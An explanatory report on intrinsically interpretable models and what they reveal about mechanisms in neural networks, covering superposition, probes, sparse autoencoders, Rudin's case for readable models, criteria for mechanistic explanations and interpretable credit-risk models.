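# Intrinsically interpretable models and what they show about mechanisms inside neural networks

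## The question and the background it needs

An intrinsically interpretable model is a machine-learning model built or trained so that people can read specified parts of its computation without a separate explanation method. A short list of if-then rules is a simple example. More recent examples include language models that predict through variables named by people, and language models trained so that most of their internal connections are zero. More commonly, researchers train a model without trying to make it interpretable and analyse it afterwards, which produces a post-hoc explanation.

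A model's mechanism is the parts inside it and the causal steps by which they turn an input into an output. Researchers hope to learn a readable model's mechanism by reading it, and to find the same mechanisms in ordinary neural networks, which nobody built to be read. The first hope can fail because a part with a sensible label may do something the label does not suggest, or because the output may be computed through parts that nobody labelled. The second can fail even when the readable model is perfectly understood, since two programs can give the same answers by different steps.

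### Inside a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for f is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b in many small steps that reduce the network's errors, and afterwards they stay fixed. The result a, the neuron's activation, depends on the input. Weights are thus somewhat like the text of a program, and activations like the values of its variables during one run. In a dense model nearly all weights are nonzero, so each neuron depends on almost every value in the previous layer.

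Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer of the network updates the list at every position, and researchers call this running list the residual stream. A layer contains two blocks, and each block reads the stream and adds its result back to it. The first, the attention block, moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads, and each head computes three short lists from the stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. The better the query at one position matches the key at an earlier position, the more of the earlier value the head adds at the later position. In "The nurse left early because she", a head might bring information about "nurse" to the position of "she". The second block, a layer of neurons, works on each position separately.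 After the final layer, the model converts the stream at the last position into a probability for every possible next token.

Because blocks only add to the stream, an analyst can split it into their contributions and remove or replace these one at a time. But all blocks share the same coordinates, and nothing in the architecture reserves a coordinate for a single idea, which makes the stream harder to interpret.

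### Why single neurons are hard to read

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it harder to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed that neurons with one clean meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

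Their proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. They trained very small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When every feature was always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, it kept all five, as directions spaced evenly around a circle.

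Rarity matters because features that are present together can produce false readings. Neighbouring spokes are 72 degrees apart. To read off a feature, the network projects the stored point onto that feature's spoke. The result is 1 if only that feature is present, about 0.31 if only a neighbour is present, and about −0.81 if only one of the two farther features is. Subtracting 0.31 and applying a ReLU removes the false readings and leaves the true one at 0.69. The scheme fails when, for instance, both neighbours are present, because their contributions add up to 0.62 and the network registers a feature that is not there. If each feature occurs independently in one input out of a hundred, this particular error happens about once in ten thousand inputs, which may be an acceptable tradeoff for three extra features.

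Suppose someone inspects the two coordinates one at a time, as one inspects neurons. If one spoke lies along the first axis, the first coordinate responds to all five features and the second to four of them. The code is orderly, but inspecting single coordinates doesn't reveal the order. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, concludes that a polysemantic network could be seen as the compressed version of a larger one in which every neuron represents a single concept, which would mean there are separate concepts to recover.

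Whether superposition explains polysemantic neurons in real language models is less settled than the toy case suggests, because neurons can be polysemantic without it. If two features lie in two dimensions, with their directions rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though there are enough dimensions for each feature to have its own.

### The basic tools

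Four techniques are common in this field. Ablation removes a part of the network, or fixes its value at zero or at its average, and records how the output changes. If the network loses an ability, the part mattered for it, but ablation doesn't show what the part contributed. Many researchers prefer the average to zero, because zero may be so abnormal for the rest of the network that some of the damage is an artefact.

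Activation patching is a more targeted method. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of", and copies one activation from the second run into the first. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that activation carried information about the landmark, and the rest of the model used it.

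A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field, that without proper experimental design, many probes appeared to extract more from random representations than from trained ones.

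The sparse autoencoder is a direct response to superposition. It is a second network, which rewrites an activation vector x as a much longer list f in which few entries are active, and then rebuilds x from that list:

f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Df + c

In a common version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|fᵢ|, the rebuilding error plus a penalty on active entries. Each column of D is a candidate feature direction, which researchers name by looking at the inputs that activate it. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that the method only approximates the model's activations, so some of what the model computes is missing from the description.

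### Explaining afterwards or building to be read

In their survey, Gao and colleagues use a causal test to separate the two approaches. A method is intrinsic if its readable components lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. A layer of named concepts passes if the prediction has to go through it, while a sparse autoencoder fitted to a finished model fails because the model runs just as well without it. A readable model must pass this test to explain itself, but the test is rather weak. Every neuron that affects the output of a dense network also lies on the path, even though the network isn't readable. The survey also counts as intrinsic some hybrid designs in which information also flows through an unlabelled side channel, so the named concepts can affect the answer and still account for only part of it.

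The best-known argument for building interpretable models is older than these designs and has little to do with language. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) wrote about parole, bail and medicine. She criticized the practice of explaining a black box by fitting a second, simpler model to its behaviour. She argued that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it were completely faithful, it would equal the original and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent, and its user cannot tell which cases those are.

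Agreement on outputs is not enough either, because the two models may compute the same outputs in different ways. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses only those two could produce the same pattern. The fitted model therefore could not show whether COMPAS uses race.

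Her alternative is to drop the black box. An algorithm called CORELS searches for the rule list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, an additional rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced three rules. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences; they predict no arrest for everyone else. According to Rudin, this list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, more than half of COMPAS surveys contain an error. Rudin proposed that no one should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

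Rudin called it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Her evidence is strongest for structured data, whose inputs are already meaningful, such as age or number of arrests. For images, she cited networks that classify by comparing parts of a picture with learned prototypes, with roughly the same accuracy as the networks they were based on. She also conceded that interpretable models can take considerable computation and expertise to build. COMPAS is a slightly awkward example for her because it is not a machine-learning model, and by her own account it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. Her claim that explanations must be wrong applies to explanations that replace a model with an approximation. Ablation and patching intervene on the model itself, and an account of one mechanism inside it can be true without predicting everything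 the model does. Her objection applies more to sparse autoencoders, since they do put an approximation in the model's place.

Rudin expects accurate, readable models to exist because finite data usually permit many models of nearly equal accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set, and a large and varied set probably includes a readable one. This reasoning supports replacing a black box with a readable model. But if many different models fit the data equally well, a readable model that matches a network's accuracy is no evidence of how the network works.

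### What "readable" can mean

So far, this report has used "readable" for both a list of three rules and a language model with millions of connections. Zachary Lipton's essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* separates three properties that people tend to conflate when they use the word. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. For example, one can prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution, but nobody had such guarantees for deep networks when the essay was written.

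Under these distinctions, linear models and decision trees are not always more interpretable than neural networks. A linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, nor is a very deep decision tree, and Lipton held that a compact neural network might be more transparent than either. Decomposability is also fragile, because the meaning of a weight can depend on which other inputs the model includes. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency, so even a weight that is easy to read is easy to misinterpret.

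CORELS's three rules are simulatable, but no language model of useful size is, whatever its design. The realistic aim for language models is decomposability, perhaps combined with simulating small pieces one at a time. A description of a part can seem intuitive to readers without being accurate, so only an experiment on the model can show that the part does what the description says.

### Why the field began with unreadable models

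Mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks through their internal causal mechanisms, developed around models that others had trained for performance. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the name to Chris Olah, who introduced it in 2020 in work on image classifiers. He wanted to distinguish the analysis of circuits (small sets of connected parts that carry out one behaviour) from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter for a classification but do not show what the network does with them. A 2021 definition compared the work to reconstructing source code from a compiled program, an analogy that presupposes a finished program written by someone else.

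Researchers had good reasons to start with existing networks. These were already capable, while the transparent models, mostly linear and additive, were too weak for complex language tasks. Ordinary networks had also turned out to be partly readable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers in the mid-2010s inspected recurrent networks by hand and found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. If such structure emerges by itself, designing for it looks unnecessary. Safety concerns were probably another reason, because people worry most about the strongest systems, and those are dense.

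Superposition makes neural networks hard to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, argue that existing methods produce readable circuits by abstracting away computations that researchers only partly understand, so a circuit may reflect the chosen abstraction as well as the model. One earlier method, built on sparse autoencoder features, needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a behaviour. The OpenAI team instead trained transformers with nearly all weights set to zero. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds evidence that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

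These transformers cannot replace black-box models the way Rudin wanted rule lists to. They need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of comparable ability, and the OpenAI team consider them unlikely to reach the frontier. Most of their value for understanding the systems in use therefore depends on whether dense networks contain similar mechanisms.

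## What makes an explanation one about mechanisms

Whether a dense network contains the same mechanism as a readable one depends on what counts as finding a mechanism, and researchers disagree about that. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four senses of the word "mechanistic". In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it finds the causal mechanisms that lead from a network's input through intermediate representations to its output. In the broad technical sense, any description of a network's internals qualifies, causal or not. The narrow cultural sense covers all work from the community that grew up around Olah's circuits research, and the broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research, especially on language models.

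The narrow technical sense of "mechanistic" helps in judging an explanation, whereas the cultural senses only concern who wrote the paper. Under the narrow sense, the researcher must look inside the network and use causal methods. Swapping "he" for "she" in a thousand prompts and recording how the answers change is a causal method, but it doesn't qualify because it doesn't examine the network's internals. Finding a neuron whose activity correlates with French text doesn't qualify either, because it involves no intervention. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that current work under the label rarely refers to causality, so much of it is probably mechanistic only in the broad sense. Some researchers want a stricter standard that requires a complete causal path from input to output, but few people have adopted it, and it would exclude most of the field's early work.

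### Parts, activities and organisation

Philosophers of science had worked on the same question in biology and neuroscience. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition of a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organisation. For example, explaining how a heart pumps blood takes more than listing its chambers, valves and muscle. The explanation must also describe how the muscle contracts and the valves open and close, and how the order of these events keeps blood moving in one direction.

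On this account, a mechanism is always responsible for some phenomenon, so researchers must describe the phenomenon before they can tell which parts belong to the mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) concludes that the usual contrast between mechanistic and behavioural research is misleading, because studying behaviour shows what needs explaining. For example, anyone who claims to have found a circuit for resolving pronouns needs to know how the model handles pronouns, including the cases it gets wrong.

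*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies this philosophy to neural networks in three steps (XAI stands for explainable AI). Decomposition splits the system into parts and its task into simpler operations, and localisation matches the operations to the parts that perform them. In recomposition, which is optional, researchers build a working model from what they have learned. Rabiza's main example is a 2021 study by Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI of neurons that detect curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They sorted the neurons of the first five layers into families and traced the weights between them. On their account, simple edge filters feed line detectors, which feed the curve detectors together with early curve detectors. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow this account, showed both networks the same synthetic images, and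 found that the handmade curve detectors closely resembled the trained ones.

This is strong evidence, because a badly mistaken account would be unlikely to produce working curve detectors. It shows that the described mechanism is sufficient for detecting curves. The original network may also do something else that contributes to the result, which ablation could test.

### Four criteria

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define the narrow technical sense in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They consider an explanation of a neural network valid as mechanistic interpretability if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

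A model-level explanation is about the network itself, not the software around it, such as the prompts, the tools or the method for picking a token. In a language model, the network is the function that maps a text to the probabilities of the next token. This criterion excludes explanations that rely on the reasoning a chatbot writes out before it answers.

An ontic explanation refers to things that exist, not to fictions that help people predict or remember. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" is a causal story, but it isn't ontic because there is no aether. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example from machine learning is an account of grokking, the sudden improvement of some networks on new data long after memorising their training data. The account relies on a hypothesised "efficiency" of circuits, which they class as non-ontic.

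A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" is ontic but does not qualify, because it has no steps. The criterion also excludes correlations (ice cream sells better on days with shark attacks), purposes (the heart exists to pump blood) and general laws (the rod expanded because all metals expand when heated). An acceptable explanation of the rod's expansion is that heating makes its atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases their average spacing and so lengthens the rod.

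A falsifiable explanation makes predictions that could turn out wrong. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), gives the counterexample that the seasons change when Zeus feels like it, an explanation compatible with any weather. "This attention head handles grammar" is not much better, unless its proponent also predicts which errors removing the head would cause.

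The ontic criterion is the hardest to apply. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define ontic explanations in terms of real, physical entities, but they also call neural networks mathematical objects and compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could detect them. To justify belief in features, they adapt the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were far from the truth. Networks predict new data well, so by this argument their representations probably correspond to something in the world. Likewise, if an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and its variables behave as expected when researchers intervene on them, it probably matches what the network does. The argument about explanations seems stronger than the one about networks because, by Rudin's argument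 about the Rashomon set, good predictions alone are weak evidence of which representations a network has. In practice, the ontic criterion requires evidence that the network uses the feature.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also separate two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match as well. This means that for every layer i and every input in a specified dataset, the explanation's value sᵢ should closely match the model's activation xᵢ. For example, one program might compute 17 × 6 by adding 17 six times, while another computes 10 × 6 and 7 × 6 and adds the results. Both return 102, so each is a behaviourally faithful account of the other. But neither is explanatorily faithful, because only the second program produces 60 and 42 as intermediate values. Applying this test to a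 network requires a way to translate activations into the explanation's variables. Theories of causal abstraction are meant to provide one.

### Marr's levels and the missing hardware

The two programs solve the same problem by different algorithms, and either could run on many kinds of machine. David Marr's book *Vision* (1982) distinguished three levels for analysing such a system. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers how these are physically realised. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) applies these levels to explainable AI. It associates the algorithmic level with questions about how a system works and the implementation level with questions about where in the system the states and steps are located.

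Ayonrinde and Jaburi place a neural network's matrix multiplications, and the chips that perform them, at the implementation level. Researchers know essentially everything about this level but still don't know the algorithm, and Marr's scheme doesn't supply it. As *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out, without some interpretation one could say only that the activation vectors are the representations and that running the network is the algorithm, which is true of every network.

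Philosophers disagree about whether an account at the algorithmic level counts as mechanistic. Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, requires a mechanistic explanation to specify all causally relevant parts and operations without placeholders. Because an algorithm can run on many kinds of hardware, a description of it leaves out the physical parts. By Craver's standard, such a description is at most what Piccinini and Craver call a mechanism sketch. Rabiza accepts that label and argues that a sketch is enough for explaining AI. An algorithm still constrains the hardware, since anything that runs it must have parts that can take on the required states. Even a purely mathematical machine can have parts that do things. Piccinini's example is a Turing machine that nobody has built, whose tape and processing device explain what it computes.

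Rabiza is probably right about most of the questions interpretability researchers ask. A model that answers "Paris" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is does so for the same reason on any chip that runs it correctly. But his defence covers only algorithms that someone has located in the network. If an algorithm is guessed from the model's answers alone, with no claim about which activations carry its intermediate values, it explains behaviour in the way that "adds 17 six times" explains the other program. Ayonrinde and Jaburi guard against this by requiring that the stages of an explanation can be found in the model's layers.

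The line between a neural network's algorithm and its implementation is also unclear, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes. The paper adds that Marr's scheme has rivals, some of which separate an algorithm from the architecture that runs it. Superposition shows why the line is hard to draw. The toy network gives false readings because it stores five features in two dimensions. This looks like an implementation detail, but an explanation that mentioned only the five features would fail to predict the false readings.

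### Four plain cases

The table applies the four criteria to three common kinds of explanation and to a model that people can read directly.

| | Model-level | Ontic | Causal-mechanistic | Falsifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Yes | Yes, but covers only pixels | No | Depends on the claim |
| Linear probe | Yes | Unproven | No | Yes |
| Induction-head circuit | Yes | Yes | For part of the path | Yes |
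| Small decision tree | Yes, but not of a neural network | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A common kind of saliency map scores each pixel by how much the output would respond to a small change in that pixel. These scores have some causal content, but they leave out the steps between the pixel and the output. It is easy to check whether brightening a pixel raises the score for "dog", but the claim that the network recognised the dog by its ears is vague until someone says what else should follow from it. Rabiza gives such methods a supporting role, since they can suggest which parts of a network to investigate, and interventions can then test the suggestion.

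A linear probe finds a direction inside the network, but that direction exists only in the trivial sense that any direction in the space of activations does. To decide whether a network represents a property, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about the property. The model must use that information, so that removing it makes the model worse at its task. And the activations must be able to misrepresent the property, so that patching in the wrong information leads to a predictable mistake. If a probe for plural subjects works, it passes the first test. To test for use, a researcher would erase the direction and see whether the model gets worse at choosing between "is" and "are". To test for misrepresentation, she would set the direction to "plural" in the activations for a sentence about one dog and check whether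 the model now prefers "are". If the direction passes all three tests, it is a step in a mechanism, though the probe doesn't show how the network computes it or how later layers use it.

Induction heads are attention heads that help a language model continue a repeated pattern, for instance by predicting "B" after "ABABA". In the usual account, a head in an earlier layer records at each position which token came just before, so each B carries the information that an A preceded it. At the final A, the query of a head in a later layer matches this information, so the later head attends to the Bs and raises the probability of B as the next token. This account describes parts of the network and how one affects the other. It also leads to a prediction that could prove false, which is that without the earlier head, the later one should no longer attend to the Bs.

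The circuit is incomplete, though. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that an end-to-end explanation would also have to cover how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern, and how it gets from attending to B to predicting B. Read literally, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement of a chain without gaps would disqualify the circuit. The scoring guide in their companion paper gives partial credit to explanations of part of the network if they could contribute to a full explanation. This more lenient reading seems better, because very little published work on language models would meet the literal requirement.

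Suppose a decision tree checks whether a patient's temperature is above 38 degrees and, if so, whether the patient has a cough. It predicts flu if both answers are yes. Both checks are parts of the program, each result determines what happens next, and anyone can work out what the tree would predict if the temperature were lower. This accounts for every step between input and output, so the tree does better on the causal criterion than the induction heads do. Yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't count reading it as mechanistic interpretability, because their definition covers only neural networks. They put decision trees in a separate category, models that are interpretable by design. In their view, mechanistic interpretability uncovers an explanation that already exists inside a trained network, while a small tree already serves as its own explanation.

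The tree is a hard case because none of the four criteria excludes it. The network's closest equivalent is what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the straightforward explanation, a complete record of the computation for one input. This record satisfies all four criteria and amounts to a formal proof that the input yields the output. For a large language model, it would contain billions of operations, and a reader would learn almost nothing from it. For the tree, it contains two comparisons, which fully explain how the tree reached its prediction. Both the tree and the network have a causal structure that can be stated in full, so the important difference between them is how much the explanation has to compress.

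Rabiza, following a classification by Doran and colleagues, lists decision trees among the systems whose users can study how inputs lead to outputs, and so probe mechanisms. This is compatible with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view if we distinguish having a mechanistic explanation from discovering one. The tree comes with a mechanistic explanation of itself, but that explanation doesn't show whether cough and fever stand in for something else in the training data. Transformers with mostly zero weights fall somewhere between the tree and a dense network, because their designers made them easier to read but researchers still have to find the circuits.

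### Ranking explanations that qualify

Even a record of billions of operations can be valid, so validity is a low bar. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore propose the Explanatory Virtues Framework, a method for first checking whether explanations are valid and then comparing the valid ones by properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They were motivated partly by a case in which two research groups described incompatible mechanisms for the same algorithmic task.

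Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework draws on four accounts of explanation. The Bayesian account contributes accuracy (how probable the explanation makes the observed data), precision (how much it rules out) and prior plausibility. Thomas Kuhn's list adds consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness (success on data that were not available when someone proposed the explanation). David Deutsch argues that an explanation should be hard to vary as well as falsifiable. In a tradition that goes back to Hempel and Oppenheim, a good explanation appeals to general laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary.

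The last of these is easiest to see in Deutsch's example. According to a Greek myth, winter comes because Persephone visits Hades once a year and her mother Demeter grieves. The myth is falsifiable, and false, since it implies that winter comes everywhere at once. But one could replace Demeter with any other grieving god and keep every prediction. The tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to replace, because the angle of the sunlight in each hemisphere follows from it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi score an explanation E of the data x as

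hv(E) = log P(x | E) − k(E)

where k measures complexity, and they call E hard to vary if it is at a local maximum, so that small edits do not improve the score. This captures the example only if the edits have to make the score worse. Replacing Demeter changes neither the accuracy nor the complexity of the myth, so it leaves the score exactly where it was. Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness, since some of their features barely affect what the model does and are effectively free parameters.

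Another formula measures co-explanation, the ability to account for several observations together:

log P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) − Σ log P(xᵢ | E)

Suppose that, under some explanation, two abilities each have a probability of one half. If they are independent, the probability of both is one quarter and the score is zero. If both come from one circuit, so that a model has either both or neither, the probability of both is one half and the score is log 2, or one bit. Induction heads score well because models seem to reuse them for many tasks. Most circuit research covers one task at a time, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate it lower for this and for its lack of general laws.

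Simplicity is harder to define. It could mean the number of entities in an explanation, the length of its description in bits, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. The usual sparse autoencoder measures simplicity by the number of active features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that using description length instead avoids some unwanted splitting of features into finer ones and gives a principled way to choose the dictionary size. The length of the shortest program is not computable in general, so researchers have to approximate it.

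Under this framework, the full record of a network's computation is accurate, precise and falsifiable, but it is very complex and predicts nothing new. It is also easy to vary, because a small change to one weight usually makes no difference to performance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find compact proofs the most promising approach, because they make the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity measurable. Researchers convert an explanation of a network into a program that proves a lower bound on the network's accuracy. Running the network on every input gives the tightest bound but takes the most computation. A good explanation allows a shorter proof with a bound nearly as tight, and in experiments, more faithful explanations have led to better bounds and shorter proofs. Nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models, where superposition adds noise.

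The framework is perhaps more useful as a checklist than as a scoring rule. A circuit diagram does not assign probabilities to data, so researchers have to add assumptions before the formulas apply. The virtues can also conflict, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi let researchers weigh them according to the explanation's intended use.

### What a strict definition leaves out

The four criteria can be criticised for excluding useful work, some of which Ayonrinde and Jaburi list themselves. Reading a model's written reasoning is not model-level. Concept-based interpretability, which explains predictions in terms of human concepts, is not causal-mechanistic, and neither is propositional interpretability, which attributes attitudes such as beliefs and goals to a model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply that the definition implies no judgement of value. All three approaches may well be useful in practice or as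 inputs to mechanistic work, and they ask only that people not call them mechanistic.

The reply is fair but incomplete, because the label is not neutral. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe financial and social incentives for established language model researchers to call their work mechanistic, so a narrower definition would disadvantage those it leaves out. But if the definition is loose enough to cover both saliency maps and circuits, readers can't tell from the label whether a paper has evidence about how an output comes about. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) argues that the usual divide-and-conquer approach to explaining AI fails to show how trained systems work as a whole, and that safety requires this understanding. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes attention shifting from what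 researchers can observe inside a model to how those observations support a mechanistic explanation.

The model-level criterion is the easiest to give up. People mostly use systems in which a model calls tools, samples several answers or works with other models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that explaining the model alone may not explain what such a system does. They also think a causal-mechanistic account of a whole system is feasible, and they attribute the field's focus on single models to its history. The criterion therefore defines what the field studies, and an explanation that fails it can still describe a mechanism.

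Their exclusion of concept-based work also needs a qualification. A probe that detects a concept in a trained network does fail the causal criterion. But a concept bottleneck, a layer of named concepts that the prediction has to go through, gives a causal explanation of at least the last part of the computation, provided the concepts mean what their names suggest.

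## When a transparent model can be accurate and its variables meaningful

Anyone who builds a readable model assumes that a model simple enough to read can predict about as well as the best black box, and that its variables mean what their names suggest. In a table of loan applications, the columns already have meanings, so the main concern is accuracy. When a network learns its own variables from images or text, both assumptions are uncertain, and high accuracy is not evidence that the variables are named correctly.

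### Additive models, rule lists and small trees

A generalised additive model predicts an outcome y from inputs x₁ to xₖ with the formula

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

E[y] is the expected outcome. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a borrower will default, it is the probability p that the answer is yes. Each function f turns one input into a number of points, and b is a constant. The function g puts the probability on a scale where the points can be added. The usual choice is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), so a total score s corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

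Suppose a lender's model has b = −0.4 and three inputs. An applicant receives 1.0 points for a mediocre credit score, 0.5 for a short credit history and −0.8 for never having missed a payment. The total is 0.3, which gives a 57 percent risk of default. If an excellent credit score contributed −1.1 points instead, the total would fall to −1.8 and the risk to 14 percent. A reader can plot each f as a curve and see exactly how that input affects the score, whatever the other inputs are. This independence between inputs is also the model's main limitation, because separate curves cannot show that high debt matters only for people with low incomes.

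Rule lists like the one from CORELS and decision trees like the one for flu can express such combinations because one rule or path can test several conditions together.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, fitted a decision tree and an additive model to data from FICO, a large US credit-scoring company. The tree, with seven leaves, classified about 72 percent of borrowers correctly, as did the additive model, with 11 inputs. Each took less than ten seconds to find. The tree relies entirely on interactions between inputs and the additive model has none, so two readable models can be similarly accurate while describing the same borrowers quite differently.

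### A credit model with readable layers

FICO released these data in 2018 for its Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. They cover about 10,000 applications for home equity lines of credit, with 23 variables from credit bureaus. The outcome is whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years, as about half did. According to Rudin and colleagues, the organisers asked for explanations of black boxes because they thought no interpretable model would be accurate enough. Chen, Lin and colleagues submitted an interpretable model anyway, described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), and won FICO's Recognition Award.

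Their two-layer additive risk model first divides each variable into intervals. One variable is the external risk estimate, a score that combines several markers of risk. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021), the team's later account, lists the points for this variable. An applicant receives 0.768 points for a score below 81, another 0.595 if it is also below 76, another 0.748 below 71 and another 0.782 below 64. Everyone with a recorded score also receives −1.094. A score of 33 therefore gives 1.799 points, and a score of 90 gives −1.094. Training prevents the points for the four thresholds from being negative, so a higher score can never raise the predicted risk.

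The model then sorts the 23 variables into ten groups, or subscales, of one to four related variables. Each subscale k computes its own probability of default, and a second layer combines the ten probabilities:

rₖ = σ(bₖ + Σ fₚ(xₚ)), r = σ(b + Σ αₖrₖ)

Here σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), each subscale's sum includes only that subscale's variables, and the weights α cannot be negative. For one applicant in the team's demonstration, the final risk is 95.2 percent. The largest contributions to the score are 1.973 from the subscale for past delinquency and 1.947 from the one for length of credit history.

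This is a small neural network with one hidden layer, but its hidden units are much easier to interpret than ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues chose which inputs each unit receives and trained each unit to predict default from those inputs alone. The delinquency unit can contain information only about the delinquency variables and whatever correlates with them. Every prediction must also pass through the ten units, so the model meets the causal criterion of the previous section.

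The team also generate short summaries of the model's behaviour. One states that the model predicts high risk for all 700 people in the data whose external risk estimate is below 63 and whose revolving debt exceeds 73 percent of their credit limit. The summary is true, but the model never applies this rule. It adds up points, and all 700 totals happen to be high. The summary is therefore behaviourally faithful for these people but not explanatorily faithful.

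The two-layer model classified 73.8 percent of held-out cases correctly, compared with 73.2 percent for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and 73.1 percent for the best neural network. The results varied by about two percentage points between test samples, so the three models are effectively tied. All three received variables that had been cut into intervals. With the original numbers as inputs, the same neural network reached only 68.4 percent. An additive model without subscales scored 73.6 percent, and plain logistic regression on the intervals scored 73.1 percent. The intervals seem to account for most of the accuracy, and the second layer mainly makes the model easier to read. This is a fairly weak test of whether interpretability reduces accuracy, because a nearly linear model does as well as anything else on these data.

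### Why a simple model often exists

Rudin's expectation that accurate, readable models exist rests on the Rashomon set, which owes its name to a film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. To define the set exactly, let L(f) be the error of model f on the training data, F the class of models under consideration, and f* the model in F with the lowest error. The set is

R = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

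With θ = 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every model in F whose error is within one percentage point of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the share of F that belongs to the set.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, explain why a large set of good models should contain a simple one. If one percent of 100,000 models are good, and a random 526 of the 100,000 are simple, the probability that none of the simple models is good is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or half a percent. If five percent are good, 104 simple models give about the same probability.

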